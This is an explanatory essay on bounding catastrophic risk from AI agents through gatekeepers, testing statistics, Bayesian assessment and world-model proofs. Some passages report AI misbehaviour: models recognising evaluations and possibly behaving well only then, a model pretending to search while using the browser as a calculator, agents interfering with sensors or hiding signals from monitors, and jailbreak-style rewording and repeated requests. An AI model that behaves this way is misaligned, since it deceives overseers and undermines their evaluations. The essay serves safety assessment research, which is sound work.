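A rule such as "never send confidential data to outsiders" is harder to enforce than a refund limit, because the gatekeeper has to identify which data are confidential. In practice it relies on a detector, often another neural network, which can make mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the chance of a violation given a fallible detector, without assuming that its mistakes are independent.

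Suppose two detectors examine a confidential file, and the gatekeeper sends it only if both miss the confidential part. Each detector misses it with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Without that assumption, let *x* be the chance that both miss it. The four possible cases then have these probabilities:

- Both miss it: *x*
- Only the first misses it: 0.1 − *x*
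- Only the second misses it: 0.1 − *x*
- Neither misses it: 0.8 + *x*

No probability can be negative, so *x* can be anything from 0 to 0.1. The best sound bound is therefore 10 percent, ten times the estimate that assumes independence. The true figure reaches 10 percent if both detectors miss the same cases, so the second detector doesn't improve the bound unless someone can show that its errors differ from the first one's.

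The same method works when either of two facts is enough for a violation. In one of Solko-Breslin and colleagues' examples, a detector estimates a 45 percent chance that one message contains confidential information and a 25 percent chance that another does. A gatekeeper that treats anything below 50 percent as "no" would clear both messages, but the chance that at least one contains confidential information could be as high as 70 percent.

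They build longer calculations from these two rules. Suppose an agent runs a redaction tool, which fails 10 percent of the time, on a file that is 90 percent likely to be sensitive. It then combines the result with a file that is 20 percent likely to be sensitive and emails it to a supplier. The first file can cause a leak only if the tool fails, so it contributes at most 10 percent. Adding the second file's 20 percent gives a sound upper bound of 30 percent, while assuming independence gives 27.2 percent. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30 percent or more, it would block the email using the sound bound but send it using the independence estimate.

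With *n* uncertain facts there are 2^*n* cases, too many to check while an agent waits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. This allows some combinations that no real probability distribution could produce, so the bound can be too high but never too low.

They compared the method with three others on recorded agent runs. One assumes independence, one turns every probability into yes or no, and one is Praline, an earlier tool that also avoids assuming independence. These are the results for 197 runs of command-line tasks, where an action counted as unsafe if its worst-case risk was above 20 percent:

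| Method | Unsafe actions it blocked | Blocked actions that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 60% | 100% |
| Yes or no | 72% | 99% |
| Praline | 100% | 98% |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

Their method took about a fifth of a second on average, and Praline took a full second. The 100 percent in the first column was expected, because "unsafe" refers to the exact worst-case bound and their method provably never goes below it. The method also almost never blocked anything unnecessarily, which is the more useful finding. But they generated the detectors' error rates at random and left out the larger tasks, for which they couldn't compute the exact bound. So the test shows that the bound is tight on small problems, but not how many real leaks the method would prevent.

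Assuming independence can also overstate risk. If two files tend to be confidential together, the chance that at least one is confidential is lower than it would be if they were independent. When all the files in the command-line tasks were correlated in this way, only 61 percent of the actions blocked under the independence assumption were unsafe, compared with 98 percent of those blocked by the new method, which can take known correlations into account.

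A limit as low as 0.1 percent looks hard to meet, because a detector that misses one confidential file in 1,000 could use up the whole limit on the first such file. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that over long runs the bound can rise to 100 percent even if every initial probability is tiny. The error rates would come from tests, so the bound would also hold only at a certain confidence level. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot influence the detector's mistakes, which is doubtful if a capable agent writes the text that the detector reads.

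### What a gatekeeper can see

A refund limit depends only on the request and the record of earlier requests, so a gatekeeper can always decide whether a refund breaks it. Bice gives the example of a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. No gatekeeper can enforce that rule, because a snowstorm can strand a passenger even if the agent does nothing wrong. The airline could instead require the agent to confirm a new booking before it cancels the old one. A gatekeeper can check this, but the airline has to judge how many stranded passengers the new rule would prevent.

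The claim "This action does not help to kill everyone" also depends on what happens after the action, which is much harder to predict. Suppose a researcher asks an agent how a certain virus enters human cells. The researcher could be developing a vaccine or a weapon. If the request and everything else on record are the same in both cases, the gatekeeper must make the same decision in both, however much computing power it has. Refusing would delay the vaccine, and approving would help with the weapon. A world model could estimate the probability that the researcher is building a weapon, but the bound would then be only as accurate as that estimate.

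A dangerous plan can also consist of harmless-looking steps. A gatekeeper with a complete record might detect that one agent had ordered all the fragments of a dangerous piece of DNA, but not that ten agents at ten companies had ordered one fragment each. Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting a gatekeeper inside the synthesiser, where it could check every order that reaches the machine, whoever placed it. It would still need a definition of dangerous DNA. On this point, the commenter who offered the bet set the exercise of writing a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on genetic engineering and pandemic defences.

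By the union bound, the chance that an agent behind a gatekeeper kills everyone is at most the chance that it gets around the gatekeeper plus the chance that actions the gatekeeper approves lead to extinction. Moon and Varshney's theorem deals with the first part if effect exclusivity holds, which leaves the second to be proved. A bound on the second part that assumes nothing about the agent has to cover the worst sequence of actions the gatekeeper would approve. That sequence is probably far from killing everyone if the agent can only open and close the valves in a brewery, and a fairly simple model might be enough to prove it. But if the agent can write to anyone in the world, the worst sequence includes the most harmful letters anyone could compose, and the bound would have to cover what their recipients might do.

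## Can testing establish the bound?

A developer who cannot prove a useful bound can still run the agent many times and count its failures. Testing needs no access to the agent's network and, if failures are easy to see, no world model. It supports an upper limit on the failure rate with a stated level of confidence, rather than a proof. How low that limit can be depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble real use.

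### Trials without a failure

Suppose an agent fails each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, the trials are independent, and testers draw them from the conditions in which people will use the agent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 0.1 percent or more, this chance would be at most 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5 percent at *n* = 2,995. So 2,995 trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 0.1 percent, and 4,603 give 99 percent.

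To get the limit for any number of trials, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

`n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3`

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Thus 300 trials without a failure support a limit of 1 percent, and 3 million support a limit of one in a million. For 99 percent confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

The rule is easy to misuse. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent does the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, they have 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and the limit is about 10 percent. Repeated attempts also make a pass less meaningful. Suppose a developer retrains the agent after every failed test and starts again, but each version still fails 0.1 percent of the time. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes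 is 64 percent.

If the claim covers a whole deployment, each trial must also be a whole deployment. For a deployment of one year, 2,995 trials take 2,995 years of running time. Testing single actions instead doesn't reduce the amount of testing. As calculated earlier, keeping the total risk over a million actions to 0.1 percent requires a limit of one in a billion per action. Establishing that limit takes about three billion actions without a failure, as many as in 3,000 deployments. Tests of single actions also miss dangers that build up over several actions, as in the *patch* example.

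### The limits of reliability testing

Flight software engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this limit would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, or over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

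Fixing bugs as they appear improves a program, but it doesn't make testing fast enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent per input after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation limit after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that each fix helps less than the last because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

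They also calculated how much a clean record should reassure an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). It therefore has only a 50 percent chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours. To be 99.9 percent sure that it will survive its next deployment, the observer needs a clean record 999 times as long as that deployment.

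Similar reasoning applies to a developer's track record. If a company's last ten products were all safe, and we started with no opinion about its methods, the chance that the next one is safe is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. That assumption is harder to make for a frontier AI model, which is meant to do things its predecessors could not.

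AI agents are easier to test in large numbers than flight computers because they are easy to copy. A thousand copies that each take one action per second would take three billion actions in five weeks. The required number of trials may therefore be feasible, but something has to judge all the results. If the judge misses half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many trials, and if it misses every failure of the most dangerous kind, no number of trials is enough.

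### What other evidence can add

An assessor usually has some evidence about an agent before testing it. For example, the agent may sit behind a verified gatekeeper or share most of its design with an agent that has worked well for years. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates before the tests begin. Hardly anyone could justify a specific distribution, yet when tests produce few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can largely determine the result.

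In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend. The prior distributions consistent with these beliefs form a credal set, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the result.

Suppose that earlier evidence makes an assessor 90 percent sure that an agent's failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts this 90 percent at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10 percent just above the 0.1 percent limit, where a bad agent is most likely to pass the tests. After 830 clean trials, Bayes' theorem gives these weights:

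- An acceptable agent: 0.9 × 0.9999^830 = 0.828
- An unacceptable agent: 0.1 × 0.999^830 = 0.044

The probability that the agent is acceptable is now 0.828/(0.828 + 0.044), or 95 percent. The assessor needed 830 trials instead of 2,995, but this 95 percent is a probability about this agent, whereas the earlier figure described how often the test method works. If the assessor starts out only 10 percent confident that the agent is acceptable, the same formula requires 5,710 trials, more than the simple rule does.

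Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

The method cannot support a limit below the lowest failure rate about which the assessor stated a belief. In the example with 830 trials, that rate is one in 10,000, so even a trillion clean trials would not support a lower limit. The least favourable prior also depends on the question. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider the chance that a program handles its next 46 tasks without failing. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, 4,602 clean trials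 put this chance at 99 percent. If the assessor commits only to a few coarse features of that prior, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 trials. Salako and Muhammad add that even small departures from independence can change such results significantly.

Most of the support for a claim about extinction risk would have to come from evidence obtained before testing. That evidence might come from a proof about part of the system, which testing would supplement but not replace.

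### Nobody can count extinctions

An aircraft's makers eventually learn from crash records if it is less safe than they believed. But nobody would survive to record a trial of an AI agent that ended in human extinction. The fact that no AI agent has killed everyone so far is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe, because nobody could have observed anything else.

Testers therefore have to count precursors, which are less serious events that would come before a catastrophe. An agent might disable its monitoring, for instance, or give someone a workable design for a pathogen. If *A* is the precursor and *K* is extinction, then:

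`P(K) = P(A) × P(K given A) + P(K without A)`

Tests can put an upper bound on P(*A*). If 2,995 clean trials put P(*A*) below 0.1 percent, the product of P(*A*) and P(*K* given *A*) is also below 0.1 percent, however deadly *A* is. But the agent might also kill everyone without *A* occurring, and trials that test only for *A* don't bound the probability of that. Ruling it out requires a world model to show that every route to extinction passes through *A*.

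A broader precursor, such as "the agent deceives a user", covers more routes to catastrophe but happens more often. If it happens in 5 percent of deployments, the overall limit of 0.1 percent requires that fewer than 2 percent of those deployments end in extinction. Showing this would also depend on a world model. Testers could instead simulate complete catastrophes, but then the simulator is the world model, and the trials estimate only the risk within it.

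Precursors can mislead even when the outcome is observable. Developers of self-driving cars report how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues warn that reading this figure as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, because companies could improve the figure without improving safety. Better driving software could also make human drivers more trusting and less alert, so they might fail to take over when they should.

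### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

The precursors themselves may be too rare to appear in a test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Each query to a language model has some probability of producing a harmful answer, and testers can often measure this probability even when it is tiny. Jones and colleagues study how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

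For example, suppose the worst query in 10 has a probability of 10^−16, the worst in 100 has 10^−8, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000. The actual method takes logarithms twice and fits a straight line to the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record-breaking events, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

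Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Most of the queries asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances, and the harmful answer was a particular sentence. Of the forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 34 percent were too low. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. When they used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 20.

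Extrapolating from the worst test queries is useful for deciding where to look for problems, and it beat a simpler statistical model by a wide margin. But it assumes that the pattern among those queries continues far beyond them. If one query in a billion triggers a separate behaviour, the ten worst queries out of 1,000 may show no sign of it. In theory, a network can have behaviour that no feasible test would find.

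A weakness of this work was that it needed a great many samples to measure the chance of *any* harmful answer, rather than of one particular sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, need fewer because they use importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the model made by altering its internal numbers. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also used estimates for 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst cases among the rest fairly accurately. The method needs access to the model's parameters.

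Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only the model's answers. Like Parulekar and Liu, they approach the rare event in stages, but they search over prompts. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But they generate their prompts from random numbers using a mathematical rule, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

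OpenAI has tested pre-release forecasts of misbehaviour against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer and have a new model write a replacement. They then count how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compare these rates with those after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by at least half.

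The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Even if none of 1.3 million independent conversations contained a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.3 per million conversations, or 2,300 per billion. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but they note that this might still miss dangers from a new model's new abilities.

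### When tests differ from use

Each of these calculations assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one site to the other.

Small technical differences between testing and deployment can make forecasts much less accurate. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the software that ran the test and the software that runs ChatGPT. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

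In another case, the testers were mistaken about the test conditions. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have. A failure rate from such a test doesn't carry over to a deployed model, which has those safeguards and isn't told that its targets are simulated.

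Attackers cause a different problem, because they choose their queries instead of drawing them at random. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Rewording a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Attackers can also repeat a request. One version of Meta's Llama gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 requests when asked once. When asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

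An agent may also recognise that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and in 0.018 percent of cases in real use.

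A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But suppose an agent recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Then only about 30 of 2,995 clean trials are evidence about its behaviour in use, and 30 trials support a limit of about 10 percent. If it recognises every test, no number of trials supports any limit.

Replaying real conversations looks like the best available remedy. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Williams and colleagues also replayed the work of coding agents, with another AI model imitating the files and websites the agents used. When a GPT-5.4 judge was asked to pick the real record from each pair, it chose the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, so it could not tell them apart.

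Even a perfectly realistic replay contains only the opportunities that past users happened to give a model. An agent waiting for a chance to seize control of a data centre will rarely find one there, and testers cannot safely give it a real one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, and that the tests might not catch such behaviour.

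## What does a proof say about the real world when the model is imperfect?

Testers cannot safely trigger a catastrophe, so a bound on its probability has to come from a world model. A proof shows that the bound holds in that model. If something the model rules out can happen in the real world, the bound may be wrong even though the proof is correct.

### The objection

Andrew Dickson set out this objection at length in 2024. A proof needs a complete set of rules to start from, and physics, chemistry and biology have none in a form that a proof could use. Dickson's example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect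 software would leave most of the risk in place.

Biology looks harder still. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data, and Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson adds that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it will never hurt anyone. Such a proof would be very valuable, so its absence suggests nobody knows how to produce one.

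A commenter on Dickson's essay who likes verified software gave an example. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests over the internet, and one harmless-looking sequence of them triggers an unknown bug in an old version of the database MySQL on someone else's server. The developer can prove what the program sends, but proving that it breaks nothing would require a model of that server, including the bug, and of every other machine the requests might reach.

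Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who offered the bet about the unpickable lock, is blunter about the problem of showing that an AI is safe. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model has "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches the world, and would rather list the specific threats and ask directly whether each could happen. Reality is also partly unknown as well as complicated, Hatfield-Dodds adds, so even with faster computers no one can simulate a biological mechanism that hasn't been discovered.

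### Models that are loose on purpose

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees with these critics that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is true whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. A safety proof needs an overapproximation, which can be vague about everything except the limits that matter.

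For viruses, this replaces Dickson's simulation of a whole body with a much smaller calculation. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so one could pair each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair would let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone, and there is no need to model how often a patient would cough. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

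The same reply addresses much of the worry about starting data, because a model that covers every body within a certain range doesn't need a map of one particular body. Someone still has to know the range, though, and that the list of surface proteins is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that must be observed. The virus test also covers only one route to harm. A dangerous sequence might instead encode a toxin, or someone might insert it into cells by other means.

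In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro gives a still looser answer on DNA, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesiser would refuse all others. He says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. The rule treats all unlisted DNA as dangerous, which is easy to verify and needs almost no biology built into the machine. But a laboratory that studies new proteins needs new sequences, so the board would have to answer the hard questions about safety every time it extended the list.

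Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | Causal models produced by machine learning and tested against models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
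| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The payment program's limit is at level 5 because the proof assumes nothing about the people who send requests. A claim about extinction cannot reach level 5, because in some possible worlds every output leads to disaster.

A *sound abstraction*, at level 4, is a simplified model that can match every step of the detailed one. If a simplified state correctly describes the detailed state now, then wherever the detailed system goes next, the simplified system can go to a state that describes it. By induction, this holds after any number of steps. Dalrymple and colleagues think present physics is accurate enough for everything an AI system is likely to do on Earth, and they name the amount of computation as a main obstacle. Another obstacle is that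 physicists use experiments to help choose their approximations. They study the freezing of water this way, rather than deriving it from quantum field theory alone, and a formal proof would have to justify each approximation they chose.

Models of laboratories, companies and governments will probably be at level 2 or 3 for a long time. An expert audit can find mistakes in such a model, but it doesn't prove that the model allows everything the world can do. The modeller can partly compensate by widening the model's ranges until they surely contain the true values.

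### What a wider range costs

In the world with *normal*, *incident* and *catastrophe* states, an incident led to catastrophe with probability 0.01. Suppose experts will say only that this probability lies between 0.005 and 0.02. The credal set for *incident* then contains every distribution over next states that gives catastrophe a probability in that range. A Markov decision process with ranges instead of exact probabilities is called an *interval Markov decision process*.

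To get a sound bound, value iteration lets an imaginary opponent choose the worst distribution in the set at every step:

`i(k) = max over q from 0.005 to 0.02 of [ q + (1 − q) × n(k−1) ]`

Catastrophe is the worst outcome, so the opponent always chooses *q* = 0.02. (If there are several possible next states, the opponent gives each its minimum probability, then gives as much of the remainder as possible to the most dangerous state, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.) The bound holds whether *q* is fixed but unknown or changes from step to step.

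The highest risk over 1,000 steps is now about 0.2 percent, so the 0.1 percent claim fails. The lowest is about 0.05 percent, so the true risk may well be under the limit, but that can't be proved from this model. If the experts decline to give any range, *q* can be 1, and the bound rises to 9.5 percent, which is roughly the chance of any incident. Proving the 0.1 percent claim requires showing that *q* never exceeds about 0.01.

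With overapproximation, people therefore need an upper limit on *q* that is both true and low, rather than its exact value. Engineers can often measure such a limit for a motor or a power line, but nobody has direct measurements of "the chance that a laboratory accident kills everyone". A range wide enough to satisfy every informed expert might well reach far above 0.01.

### Can people be modelled this way?

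Dalrymple and colleagues would assign each person a set of possible behaviours. This set has to leave out some things that people could physically do, such as starting a war over an email, so the proof is sound only if nobody ever does them.

One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another reader pieced together an answer from Ammann's remarks about hidden messages. One could assume that no message shorter than *N* bits can manipulate a person into doing something terrible, and then limit the number of bits the agent can send. Ammann would do this by making the agent prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution meets the specification. The agent then can't encode anything in its choice of solution, and can convey at most one bit by answering or declining to answer. People would stop using it after *N*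 answers.

This would let some useful work through, such as finding the single cheapest schedule for a set of power stations, but no email, medical plan or computer program is uniquely correct. Ammann would accept a limited choice among solutions instead, but one paragraph of English can carry hundreds of bits. The second reader pointed out that an agent might also signal through how long it takes to reply, and that nobody knows a safe value for *N*. A unique answer can also be dangerous in itself if the question was dangerous.

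Ammann accepts that the approach has a narrow scope and sees it as suited to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. In Ammann's view, it is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of particular individuals, and it is not a promising way to build a safe chatbot. It also isn't meant for an AI that could discover and exploit new physics, because no model based on known physics would cover those discoveries.

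Hatfield-Dodds replied that this is frustrating because advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether guarantees are feasible, and about powerful AI in general when asked why guarantees matter. Hatfield-Dodds also called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". That goes too far as a general statement, because they exist for the braking vehicle and the small control systems with neural certificates. But the word is fair for the extinction claim, which concerns an agent that deals with people, because nobody has yet proposed a set of human behaviours that is both believable and narrow enough to be useful.

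Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reason for hope. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. They argue that this is possible only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an AI carrying out a plan needs to predict the world only along that plan and can correct mistakes on the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan the agent might adopt before the agent starts. The AI's own model might also be a mass of parameters that no one can audit.

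### Noticing that the model is wrong

Ammann also replies that a runtime monitor can supplement the proof. The monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows, and hand control to a cautious backup if they differ. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that imitated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody proved how accurate the springs were, but a monitor could detect if the ball began to bounce differently than in the simulation.

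How much monitoring helps depends on which part of the model is wrong. In the three-state world, the model predicts about ten incidents in 100,000 steps. A count of twenty would justify stopping the agent, since that would happen less than once in 200 such periods if the model were right. But a monitor can detect that incidents escalate with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01 only by observing catastrophes. Monitoring is therefore good for catching errors about common, recoverable events, but nearly useless for checking the escalation probability, which matters most here. A capable agent might also interfere with the sensors.

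A proof's guarantee is conditional on the model, so the certified risk is not yet the risk in the real world, and it is sensible to check at runtime whether the model holds. Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That seems unfair, since a conditional guarantee leaves the condition to be checked.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for getting from one to the other. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and that someone has proved that the agent meets its specification over *n* steps of the model. Then the agent should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

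`(1 − e)^n`

Model errors add up in the same way as the risk per action, so keeping their total under 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps requires an error per step, *e*, of about one in a million. If the proof allows some risk within the model, that risk and the model error together must stay under the limit.

The rule treats every error as fatal, which is cautious. It also assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most *e* if the model has made no earlier errors. This assumption is weaker than independence. If we know only the overall chance of an error at each step, the union bound gives almost the same answer.

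A more doubtful assumption is that *e* applies to the steps *this agent* brings about. Suppose a model is wrong in one in a million ordinary situations. An agent that searches for high-reward actions that the model rates as safe is, in effect, searching for places where the model may be too optimistic. It could find one of the model's errors on its first day, and measuring *e* in ordinary situations would not reveal this risk.

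Ammann's remaining reply is that every safety argument rests on beliefs about the world, and with a world model those beliefs are at least written down where others can examine them. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an implicit one, but it doesn't show that the explicit model is accurate to one part in a thousand. Omohundro adds that engineers already manage the complexity of the world with simplified models and design rules. That is true, but nobody can refine a model of human extinction by learning from failures, which is how engineers often improved their rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report, for example, that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent.

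### A proof that includes the camera

Proofs exist for some physical systems, and some allow for errors in what the system perceives. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois works on cars and aircraft that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the group's method to driving with a speedometer that may be off by 5 miles per hour. The driver can be sure of not speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit.

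The method uses a *perception contract*, which lists, for each true state of the vehicle, all the estimates that the network might produce. It is an overapproximation of the network, and it leaves out how the network works. The argument then has two parts:

1. Prove that the vehicle stays safe for *every* sequence of estimates that the contract allows.
2. Show that the network's real estimates stay within the contract.

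Suppose we add a contract to the vehicle that must stop before a line, stating that its distance sensor is wrong by at most 2 metres. If the vehicle is moving at 5 metres per step and the sensor reads 20 metres, the line is at least 18 metres away. Another step at that speed leaves at least 13 metres, and the vehicle needs 10 to stop, so the gatekeeper allows it. If the next reading is 15, the line is at least 13 metres away, and another step at the same speed might leave only 8, so the vehicle has to brake. It brakes one step earlier than it would with a perfect sensor, but the proof holds even when the sensor is off by up to 2 metres.

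Mitra's group first did this for lane keeping, which takes three variables to describe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, with models of 6 and 12 dimensions. An algorithm adjusts the contract using both data and the safety requirement. The analysis produces a set of conditions under which the aircraft can touch down safely, and can also identify conditions that might break the guarantee, such as a low sun. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts while the vehicle is running. The controller computes which true states could have produced the current estimate and acts as if the riskiest of them were real.

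Only the first part of the argument is a proof. A camera image depends on weather, light, dirt and whatever is in front of the lens, and nobody has a complete model of all that. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore checks the contract against recorded data instead of proving it, so the final guarantee has a confidence level and holds only in conditions similar to those in the data.

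This partly answers Dickson's point about precedent. The proof covers the motion of a real kind of vehicle, not just its software, and it replaces a vague worry about neural networks with a question testers can study, which is how often the estimates violate the contract. It succeeds because position and speed are easy to define and testers can compare the estimates with the true values. Neither condition holds when an agent estimates whether a customer is a terrorist.

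### Learning which models to fear

The people who build a credal set have to choose its members. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether they could use data to make that choice. Their system starts with a list of *theories*, which are complete probabilistic models of the world, and gives each a prior probability. As observations arrive, it uses Bayes' theorem to update each theory's probability, and the result is called the theory's posterior. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the aim is to bound that probability under the *true* theory without knowing which one that is.

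Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Because the majority may be wrong about a danger, a vote isn't safe. Using the highest risk estimate from any member would be safe, but one member with absurdly high estimates could then block every action. The solution is to use the highest estimate among only those members whose theories remain plausible.

Their main theorem applies when theories are ranked by posterior and each one is kept if it has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is *always* among those kept, however much data arrives. The highest chance of harm among the kept theories is then an upper bound on the true chance.

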